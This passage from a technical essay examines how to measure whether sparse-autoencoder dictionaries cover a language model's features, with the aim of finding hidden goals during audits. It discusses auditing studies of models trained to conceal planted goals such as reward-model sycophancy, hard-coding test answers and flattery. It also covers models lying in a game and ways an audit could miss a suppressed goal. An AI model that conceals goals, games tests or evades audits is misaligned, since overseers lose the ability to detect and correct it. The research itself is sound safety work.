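An auditor who had read the smallest GPT-2 dictionary could therefore claim 92 per cent coverage using zero ablation as the baseline, or 88 per cent using mean ablation. The reconstruction raises the loss by the same amount in both cases, but the denominator differs. Dividing 0.124 by 0.085 shows that zero ablation raises GPT-2's loss about 1.5 times as much as mean ablation. In Gemma, the ratio is only about 1.2, so the choice of baseline also affects comparisons between models. The share of loss left unrecovered by the largest GPT-2 dictionary is about 1.2 times that of the smaller Gemma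 dictionary under zero ablation, and 1.5 times under mean ablation.

The baseline can matter far more than this, and a component can look essential or irrelevant depending on which one is used. *an evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* considers a component whose output is the same non-zero number on every input in a test. Setting that number to zero may ruin the model's performance. Replacing it with the component's output on another of those inputs changes nothing, because the two outputs are identical.

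High scores are also easier to get than they look. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss of 3.139 for GPT-2 Small on ordinary web text, using natural logarithms. One of the paper's SAEs raised it by 0.145. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the SAE recovers 98 per cent of the loss relative to that baseline. Yet the same increase lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 13 per cent. When Gao and colleagues inserted their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

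Despite these problems, loss recovered captures information that explained variance misses. Across the eight GPT-2 dictionaries, the unrecovered loss falls by a factor of about four, while the squared error falls by a factor of 2.4. Larger dictionaries therefore reduce the damage to the model's output more than the drop in squared error would suggest. The two measures may also move in opposite directions. A personal research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), describes a case where explained variance rises with scale while the model's behaviour gets worse, though this is weak evidence until someone replicates it.

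Loss recovered also compares averages, so an SAE that makes some predictions better and others worse can appear harmless. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this by measuring how far the model's next-token distribution with the SAE inserted is from the original one. It is positive whenever the two differ, so changes on different tokens cannot cancel out.

### SAE errors and random errors

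Measuring the model's output adds to the FVU because the effect of an SAE's error depends on its direction as well as its length. Engels and colleagues report that Gurnee (2024) compared the SAE's reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer. An auditor might therefore worry that SAEs systematically omit what the network needs most.

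But a random error may do too little harm to be a fair comparison. Activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and a random error falls mostly in directions that the network seldom uses. Engels and colleagues cite two follow-ups, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, in which the excess harm disappeared when the random direction was replaced with the difference between two real activations. SAE errors therefore seem to be about as harmful as other errors in directions that real activations take. Whether two errors have equal length also depends on the coordinates, so stretching an axis would change which random errors are comparable.

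### Training a dictionary to preserve the output

An ordinary SAE learns only to reproduce activations, so it may use latents to represent details that hardly affect the output. Braun and colleagues trained end-to-end SAEs, which instead minimise the KL divergence between the model's original output and its output when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. They kept a penalty on the sum of the coefficients and left the model unchanged. In a second version, they added a term for errors in the activations of later layers, to discourage the SAE from producing the right output through different computations in those layers.

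The SAEs were trained on GPT-2 Small and had 46,080 latents each. At the same L0, both kinds of end-to-end SAE caused less than 45 per cent of the loss increase that an ordinary SAE caused. Giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much training text did not noticeably narrow the gap. The table compares three layer 6 SAEs with similar effects on the loss.

| What the SAE learns to reproduce | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
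|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The third dictionary covers slightly more than the first as measured by loss recovered, although the auditor has 11,000 fewer descriptions to read. The descriptions are also no worse, since latents from the first and third kinds of SAE scored about the same in an automated test at similar L0.

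The second dictionary reveals a weakness in the measure. Its reconstructions lead to nearly the same output as the first's, but the activations at every later layer are much further from the originals. Braun and colleagues infer that the model may be reaching its output through different computations. An auditor who read this dictionary could learn how to imitate the model's output without learning how the model produces it. When Braun and colleagues retrained this kind of SAE with another random seed, it learned quite different latents. Two auditors could therefore report the same loss recovered after reading dictionaries with little in common. The extra term for later activations largely removed both problems, so a high score is more credible if the later activations also match.

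### Attribution graphs

A single SAE covers one layer, but a hidden goal might involve a chain of steps across many layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, traces such chains with cross-layer transcoders. Each latent of a transcoder reads the activation at one layer and helps reproduce the output of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in that layer and all later ones. MLPs are the parts of the network that process each token separately.

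When the researchers replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with transcoder latents, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of their test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model got right but with less than 80 per cent confidence. To study a single prompt, they added back the reconstruction errors at every layer and held the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, so that the output matched the original model's exactly on that prompt.

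They draw this computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the possible next tokens, and the reconstruction errors. Each edge shows how strongly one node contributes to another. Error nodes have no incoming edges and no description, so an explanation cannot be traced back past them.

Two scores measure how much of the graph avoids error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that an analyst can trace back to the prompt through latents alone. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by that node's influence on the output. Suppose the output gets 80 per cent of its input from one latent and 20 per cent from an error node, and the latent gets half its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5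 = 0.40. The output has a weight of 1 and the latent a weight of 0.8, so the completeness score is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8 ≈ 0.67.

On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 using cross-layer transcoders with 10 million latents. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, scored 0.37 and 0.78 with the same total number of latents. The replacement score was more than a third lower, while the completeness score was almost the same.

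A likely reason is that the replacement score falls with every extra step. The path lengths here come from a different prompt, where the average path through the graph had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones. If each step loses 20% of its input to errors in the first case and 22% in the second, the fractions left are 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, which are close to the two replacement scores.

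The replacement score therefore depends on how many steps a dictionary uses to describe a computation, and a description with fewer steps is not always more accurate. When the model completed an analogy about capital cities, ordinary transcoders showed a seven-step path through latents for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this path into the first layer. If the real model does go through such a chain, the cross-layer graph omits it but still gets a higher score.

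Larger dictionaries raise the scores too, but do not make the graphs better at predicting experimental results. The researchers changed activations in the graph's version of the model and in the original model, then compared the effects. After one layer, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged over later layers. With larger dictionaries, the effects agreed slightly less in direction and less in size.

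The scores can also reflect how much of a graph an auditor has read. Full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes and count them as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. An auditor who reads 55 descriptions can therefore report 70 per cent on that prompt, which is far more informative than 55 out of 10 million. But the figure applies to only one prompt and one next token, and the nodes on another prompt may be entirely different.

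Neither score measures some parts of the computation. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. When a model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the "B" in the prompt, but left out how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The graph also shows only active latents, so if a model suppresses a latent that represents a hidden goal during an audit, that latent will be missing from the graph without lowering either score.

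Error nodes are most common where an auditor might most want an explanation. In one test, a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals asked for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to those words. The prompt was unlike the transcoder's training text, so an average score on ordinary prompts would have been a poor guide to coverage on this one.

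### A certificate for the reconstruction

All of these figures come from samples of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive an upper limit on the model's average loss over all text from the same source, using the SAE's reconstruction as a stand-in for the model's own activations. They first run the SAE on a set of calibration text and collect every latent that activates. They call this set the pool. On separate test text, they then measure

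- the loss of the model when it runs on reconstructions that use only the pool
- the average change in loss that the SAE causes
- the share of inputs that need a latent outside the pool.

They multiply the third figure by the largest possible change in loss and add a margin for sampling error. The sum is the certificate, an upper limit that holds with 95 per cent probability. To keep the loss finite, they average every prediction with a uniform distribution.

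At layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, with 10,000 test inputs, the certificate in bits is

6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 ≈ 7.92.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if its bound on the loss is below 16.97 bits, the loss of a uniform guess. This test is easy to pass. The model's own loss is about 5.3 bits, and they could bound it at about 5.5 without using the SAE. The certificate at layer 20 also passes, although the model's most likely next token is the same with and without the SAE only 36 per cent of the time.

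At layers 4 to 16, no amount of test text would make the certificate informative. At layer 4, the two most likely tokens agree less than 1 per cent of the time. Part of this may come from the test, which keeps 64 active latents per token, whereas the Llama SAEs were trained with 192. The layers of GPT-2 Small differ much less. For all three models tested, the certificates also became uninformative on sequences of random tokens, so they apply only to text like that used in the test.

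The pool is more useful to an auditor than the certificate because it relates the number of latents to those that new inputs require. With 280,000 tokens of calibration text, the Llama pool contained 97.8 per cent of the dictionary, yet about 25 per cent of the test inputs required a latent outside it. With eight times as much text, the pool grew to 99.7 per cent of the dictionary, and only 0.3 per cent of inputs required a latent outside it. An auditor who has read 98 per cent of a dictionary may therefore still find that about a quarter of inputs require a latent they have not read.

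Those unread latents hardly matter when coverage is measured by the model's output. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also removed every latent that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the larger calibration set, which excluded about 17,000 more latents than the full pool did. Nearly 89 per cent of the inputs needed at least one latent outside this smaller pool, but the loss rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. By this measure, an auditor could leave those 17,000 latents unread and lose almost no coverage. But if a hidden goal has a latent in the dictionary and appears only in rare circumstances, its latent is likely to be among them.

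### What a score based on the output can miss

Like explained variance, output-based measures don't change when latents are renamed or split, as long as the auditor has read the whole dictionary. An auditor who has read only part of it can remove the unread latents and measure how much of the loss the remaining ones recover, but the result again depends on how the dictionary divides the network, as in the coloured shapes example.

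Even within one dictionary, the coverage an auditor gains from reading a latent depends on which others they have already read. If either of two latents is enough for the right prediction, each recovers 100 per cent alone, and so do both together. If the prediction needs both, each recovers nothing alone. Coverage therefore can't be calculated by adding up a fixed amount for each latent, the way a seabed search adds up the areas searched.

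A dictionary can also reproduce the output without helping anyone understand it. A perfect copy of the activations would recover all of the loss, even if nobody could say what any number in it represented. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee learned structure either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs for networks with random weights often reconstruct activations about as well as SAEs for trained networks do. Coverage measured this way can also be high when most of the network is unexamined, because the output may depend mostly on a small part of it. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small subgraph, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the most probable part of a language model's output distribution.

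For a hidden goal, choosing the inputs is the hardest problem. On ordinary text, the model's output may be almost the same with or without the goal, so a dictionary that lacks the goal would lose almost nothing. As with explained variance, checking individual inputs instead of the average helps only if one of them activates the goal.

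## Checking a dictionary against a list of known features

So far the auditor has had to judge a dictionary without knowing what it should contain. If someone could list the network's features in advance, coverage would be the share of the list that the dictionary contains. The list would be the space, each entry would count equally, and an entry would count as searched if some latent matched it. Splitting a latent or changing the seed may change which entries have a match, but not how many entries are on the list.

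This share can also be used in search theory. If a hidden goal is equally likely to be any entry on the list, the share is the probability that the dictionary has a latent for that goal. The first section used an assumed value of 0.4 for this probability. A measured value would be better, but its reliability depends on the quality of the list.

### Artificial data

Researchers can be certain that a list of features is correct if they generate the activations themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and added up about 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. For each true feature, they looked for the latent with the highest cosine similarity to it.

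TopK was compared with three other types of SAE. BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU sets a coefficient to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

In the more realistic version of the data, the most common features were active in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent.

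Almost all the recovered features were common. In the data, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activity, and the most common 43 per cent account for nearly 99 per cent. TopK's additional features did not raise its explained variance above that of the others. This is unsurprising because rare features contribute so little to the variance.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The researchers think TopK's stricter limit on active latents allows fewer alternative ways to represent the same activations.

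In these data, each feature is active independently of the others, which is unlikely in a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a larger artificial benchmark with correlated features and hierarchies. They argue that an SAE design that fails even here, where features are directions by construction, is unlikely to work on a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four types on this benchmark. A TopK SAE with 20 active latents and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 both explained about 89 or 90 per cent of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

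Even when the true features are known, a dictionary's measured coverage depends on the choice of denominator. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes tests of SAEs with 4,096 latents on a version of the benchmark with 16,384 features, on the assumption that such an SAE learns roughly the first 4,096. One control, an ideal dictionary made of exactly those 4,096 directions, gets a perfect score for agreement with the true features, although it contains only 25 per cent of them.

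### The wrong L0

Korznikov and colleagues could set L0 correctly because they knew how many features were active. Nobody knows this number for a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used artificial data to test what happens when L0 is set incorrectly.

Their smallest example has five perpendicular features, each active 40 per cent of the time, so two are active on average. One of them, the companion, tends to be active when each of the other four is. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. The researchers then started another SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the companion's direction. When the companion instead tended to be inactive while the others were active, the latents took on a negative component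 of that direction.

An SAE that cannot activate enough latents lowers its error by mixing features that often occur together into the same latent. In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. An auditor who chose between them by explained variance would reject the correct one. An SAE trained with an L0 of 18, which is too high, also mixed features but still learned many of them correctly.

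Mixed latents can also pass a recall test. Suppose a latent points along one feature plus half of another that is perpendicular to it. Its cosine similarity with the first feature is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, which is above the threshold of 0.8. The auditor would count the first feature as covered, even though the latent's description may not distinguish the two features.

For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how strongly a dictionary's directions overlap with arbitrary activations. This overlap should be small for most latents if each represents one feature. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 were also the best at identifying known concepts from a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the researchers conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

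Raising L0 may cause other problems. Lim and colleagues found that SAEs for Pythia-70m shared far fewer latents between seeds at k = 256 than at k = 64. That model is much smaller, so the right L0 for it may be lower too.

### Random directions as a baseline

When researchers have no list of the network's true features, they often test a dictionary on a short list of concepts that people can label, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. In this kind of recall test, they find the latent that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it and measure its accuracy. Guessing has an expected accuracy of 0.5. To see how well a dictionary can score without learning the network's features, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which some parts stayed random.

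The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, while leaving other facts alone.

| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy of the best latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions stay near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
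| Random directions, never changed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder, never changed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

A dictionary of unchanged random directions scored 0.692 on the concept list, and the trained one scored 0.721. With tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with almost any broad concept by chance, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that the dictionary contains the network's own features. Training did help on average, and the trained SAE was significantly more accurate than the partly random one in 21 of 30 comparisons across layers, models and types of SAE.

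The second row is less damaging than it looks. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, and the researchers calculate that a given feature direction has practically no chance of lying within that range. The latents' descriptions still scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. But a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn towards it until their similarity is 0.6, so these latents could have learned a good deal about the network's features even if none would count as a match at 0.7. The fully frozen SAEs are a cleaner control, and they do noticeably worse on explained variance and causal editing.

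### Chess and Othello

Board games give researchers a longer and more precise list. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models, one trained on transcripts of chess games and the other on transcripts of Othello games. Neither model was given the board positions, but earlier work had shown that their activations encode where the pieces are.

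Each known feature is a property that is either true or false of a board position. The chess list covers each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, which gives 768 properties, such as "a white knight is on f3". The Othello list has 128, because there are only two colours of disc. A separate chess list has 14 kinds of strategic property, including checks, pins, forks and the right to castle.

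A latent counts as "on" if its coefficient exceeds a fraction t of the largest value it reaches in the data. Its precision for a property is the share of positions where it is on that have the property. Its recall is the share of positions with the property where it is on. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For each property g in the list G, the researchers take the best score that any latent i achieves, after trying ten values of t, and then average over the list:

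coverage = (1/|G|) × Σ_g max_(i,t) F1(i, t; g).

Suppose one latent is on only when there is a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. The knight is on f3 whenever the latent is on, so the latent's precision for the knight is 1. If it is on in a fifth of the positions with that knight, its recall is 0.2 and its F1 is 0.33. A coverage of 0.5 could therefore mean either that half the properties have a latent or that every property has a mediocre one.

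A second measure, board reconstruction, uses latents in combination. For each property, it takes every latent that is at least 95 per cent precise, predicts the property whenever any of those latents is on, and scores the resulting board. The table gives the best scores for the positions of pieces. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, which researchers train on labelled board positions to detect one property.

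| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes show that the activations contain almost everything on the list. The dictionaries also contain most of it, but usually spread over several latents, each of which responds to a particular arrangement of pieces. To combine those latents, the researchers had to know which properties they were looking for. The coverage score better reflects the situation of an auditor who reads latents one at a time without such a list.

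The random network's score is a natural baseline, so we can set it to 0 and the probe's score to 1. On this scale, the chess SAE scores (0.48 − 0.11) / (0.98 − 0.11), or 43 per cent, and the Othello SAE scores 35 per cent, although its raw score is slightly higher.

For some strategic properties, the correction removes nearly the whole score. The best latent for "the player can give check" scored 0.54 in the trained network and 0.52 in the random one. This may be partly because a latent that is always on can get a similar score. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the property's frequency p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.52 if the player can give check in 35 per cent of positions. Other properties, such as whether the player still has a queen, are easy to guess from the number of moves so far.

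Despite these complications, the score has an advantage over a count of latents because it measures how well a dictionary matches a given set of properties. SAEs with 8,192 latents had higher coverage than SAEs with 4,096 because they matched those properties better, although the two sizes looked equally good on loss recovered and L0.

### Why the model may use a different list

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list reflects what researchers know about the games. The models seem to represent the board differently, since probes for "mine" (the pieces of the player whose turn it is) and "yours" succeed where probes for "white" and "black" pieces fail.

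Suppose the dictionary has a perfect latent for "my knight on f3". On white's turns it agrees exactly with the listed property "white knight on f3". On black's turns it is off, apart from the rare cases where black has a knight there. Over all turns, its precision is close to 1 and its recall is about 0.5, so its F1 is about 0.67. Scoring against the list would therefore penalize a latent that captures the model's own feature perfectly. The researchers avoided this problem by using only activations from just before white's moves, but they could do so only because earlier work had discovered how the models represent the pieces.

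The list may also contain properties that the model does not represent. Even the linear probes scored only 0.67 for pins and 0.68 for forks, so the chess model may not have a direction for either. The dictionary's low scores of 0.33 and 0.38 would then be partly due to the list. If the model uses a feature that nobody listed, the score does not measure whether the dictionary contains it.

Small changes to the list can greatly change a dictionary's score. The researchers leave out pieces on their starting squares, because the number of moves played predicts well whether those pieces are still there. An SAE for the chess model's first layer, where the activations contain very little information about the board, scores 0.01 for board reconstruction when these pieces are left out and 0.52 when they are included.

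### London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet

Nobody can write out a complete list of features for a general language model, but researchers can test families of concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, training SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on its middle layer.

To look for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase naming it and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether the description specifically picked out the concept. For Richard Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail and "especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass.

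When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough and tens of individual streets in many areas. But when Templeton and colleagues searched their largest dictionary, they found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. The model's answers are an independent check on the dictionary because they show that the model has information about the remaining boroughs too.

A reconstruction can keep information about a feature even if the dictionary has no latent for it. The researchers point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Some of the missing boroughs may be represented by combinations like this, which an auditor reading individual descriptions would probably miss.

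Templeton and colleagues also checked which concepts had a latent. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four families (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. In all four families, common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

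| Latents | Dead | Live latents | Even chance of a latent at roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

A dictionary 32 times as large reached concepts only about 11 times as rare, because most of the new latents were dead. The researchers expect that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

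This result is the closest thing so far to the detection curve of a sensor at sea. It gives the chance that a dictionary has a latent for a concept as a function of how common the concept is, rather than a single coverage figure. The curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide once frequency is measured relative to the number of live latents. But the researchers established this for things with unambiguous one-word names. A hidden goal may have no name, and the auditor may not know how often it is active in the SAE's training text.

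The rule is also based on three SAEs trained in 2024, and later work makes extrapolating from it riskier. In the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, common features that form curves or surfaces can take up many of the extra latents, so a dictionary with a billion live latents might not cover concepts as rare as the rule predicts. Other researchers have found that an SAE can learn latents for rare concepts without a larger dictionary if it trains on different text.

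### Changing the training text

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started from a general SAE with 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma 2B. To help it represent rare concepts in physics, they used a small sample of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a web collection. They then continued training the SAE on that text. For comparison, they continued training the same starting SAE on the whole collection.

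The list was the vocabulary of physics papers, grouped by frequency. A token counted as present if it was among the ten tokens that at least one latent most strongly promoted in the model's output. At the same L0, the specialised SAE captured a much larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. The dictionaries were the same size and started from the same point, so the difference came from the text they were trained on.

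Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss so that training would pay more attention to badly reconstructed examples. Instead of averaging the losses, they used

(1/t) × log(mean of e^(t × loss)).

For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2. With t = 2, the formula gives about 2.66, and as t grows, the result approaches the larger loss, 3. SAEs trained this way detected more rare concepts but gave less precise control over individual ones. An auditor who mainly wants to avoid missing a concept might accept that tradeoff.

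In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs from scratch on about 195,000 medical questions with their answers. Compared with the general Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2, theirs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance and had latents for clinical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. They conclude that a specialised SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its field requires. The SAEs' small reconstruction error only weakly supports "all", because missing a feature that is rare even in medical text would add little to the error.

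The frequency rule suggests why specialisation works. Suppose the name of a disease appears once in 50 million tokens of web text and once in 50,000 tokens of medical text. If the rule holds for both kinds of text, a general dictionary needs about 50 million live latents to have an even chance of including the disease, and a medical dictionary needs about 50,000. The medical dictionary would probably have fewer latents for London boroughs than the general one.

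Recall therefore depends on how well the training text fits the list. The same network can have one dictionary that covers most of the listed features about medicine and another that covers most of those about London, and neither score describes the whole network. An auditor who suspects that a model misbehaves when it reviews code can train an SAE on code reviews. This improves the chance of finding a latent for that behaviour, but reduces coverage of areas where the auditor thinks misbehaviour is less likely.

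### From recall to detection probability

If an auditor measures a recall of 0.6 on a list, this suggests that another concept of the same kind, about as common in the training text and judged by the same matching rule, has about a 0.6 probability of having a latent. The estimate applies to a hidden goal only if the goal resembles the listed concepts. People also tend to list concepts that are easy to name and reasonably common, which are the ones dictionaries represent best.

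This difference affects the probability of a hidden goal after a failed search. With the earlier prior of 0.3, suppose an auditor recognises a relevant latent with probability 0.75. If the goal is as likely to have a latent as a London borough is, d = 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and finding nothing lowers the probability of a hidden goal to 0.19. If the goal is so rare that it has only a 5 per cent chance of a latent, d is about 0.04 and the probability stays at 0.29. The auditor has done the same reading in both cases and cannot tell from the list which one applies. Tests in which researchers plant a goal in a model at least use something closer to the target than boroughs and chess pieces.

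## Models with a deliberately planted goal

Researchers can also measure the detection probability without first estimating coverage, so they don't have to choose a dictionary size or decide how much weight to give each latent. They train a goal into each of several models, let auditors who don't know the goals search for them, and count how many the auditors find. The count depends on whether each goal has a latent, whether the auditors recognise it, and what other tools they use.

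### One model and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden goal and conceal it, then asked four teams to identify the goal. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as reward-model sycophancy, which means seeking high scores from the network that rates a model's answers during training. It reports that teams identified the goal by inspecting active latents, and that SAEs were among several techniques in the exercise.

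Seth and Sankarapu (2026) report in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to the data. The teams differed in both data and tools, so this comparison cannot isolate what the SAEs contributed.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which suggests a d of 0.75. But all four searched the same model, so the game tested only one goal.

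People cannot usefully repeat an auditing game, because they know the answer after the first attempt. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes language model agents that can start afresh each time. An agent with chat access, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data found the planted goal in 13 per cent of runs. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Four independent runs would have a 43 per cent chance of at least one success. If many more than four agents were pooled, either they tended to fail in the same way or the pooling lost some correct answers.

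Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning the game. It had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on other models.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of targets. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, several of which are habits more than goals. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, need a particular setting.

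The four versions combine two ways of planting a behaviour with milder or stronger training against confessing it. The researchers planted the behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 documents that describe it.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target and, in most set-ups, use one additional tool. At the end of a run it named ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The auditor did 16 runs with each tool on each model. The table gives the results for six of the 13 set-ups.

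| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated test of risky behaviour | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues a piece of raw text. In another method, the target writes a message as if it were the user. In prefilling, the auditing agent supplies the first words of the target's answer. All three methods worked well only when a second model generated many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the methods did no better than ordinary chat.

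SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The SAE tool ran the target on 50 prompts, took the 50 most active latents on each token, and returned those that seemed meaningful. The dictionary came from the original Llama, before any behaviours were planted, so it may have lacked latents for some of them.

The SAE helped in one case. Four of the models express scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. On one of them, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about these topics. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did better, with 14 of 16.

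In another case, the planted behaviour was to hard-code the answers to test cases in programming tasks. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and failed to identify the behaviour. A coverage fraction would count those latents as searched, whereas the success count correctly records the run as a miss.

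### Latents labelled "deception"

An auditor who searches for features by label needs the labels to be right. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Secret Agenda*, using a prompt to provoke lies rather than planting a goal. They gave models the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads one side and can most easily win by lying about its role. All 38 models lied at least once, although each was tested only 2 to 30 times.

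The researchers then looked at a public dictionary for Gemma 2, whose labels a language model had written. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the latents they expected to see, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. They also turned deception latents in Llama 3.3 70B down to the minimum, and the model still lied. When they did the same to a latent for bananas, the model stopped mentioning bananas.

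DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that either the labels are inaccurate or the dictionary does not capture the mechanism behind the lies. They may also have searched for the wrong property. If the model represents its answer as playing a role or keeping a secret, the deception latents could have accurate labels and still be inactive. The secrecy latent fits this explanation, but in a game about secret roles it might also activate when a player tells the truth.

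An auditor could test these explanations by ignoring the labels and comparing every latent's activity on lies and on truthful answers to similar prompts. If some latent's activity reliably differs, the dictionary has a useful entry, and the problem is the label or the search term. If no latent's activity differs but a linear probe can separate the lies from the truthful answers, the dictionary probably lacks the latent.

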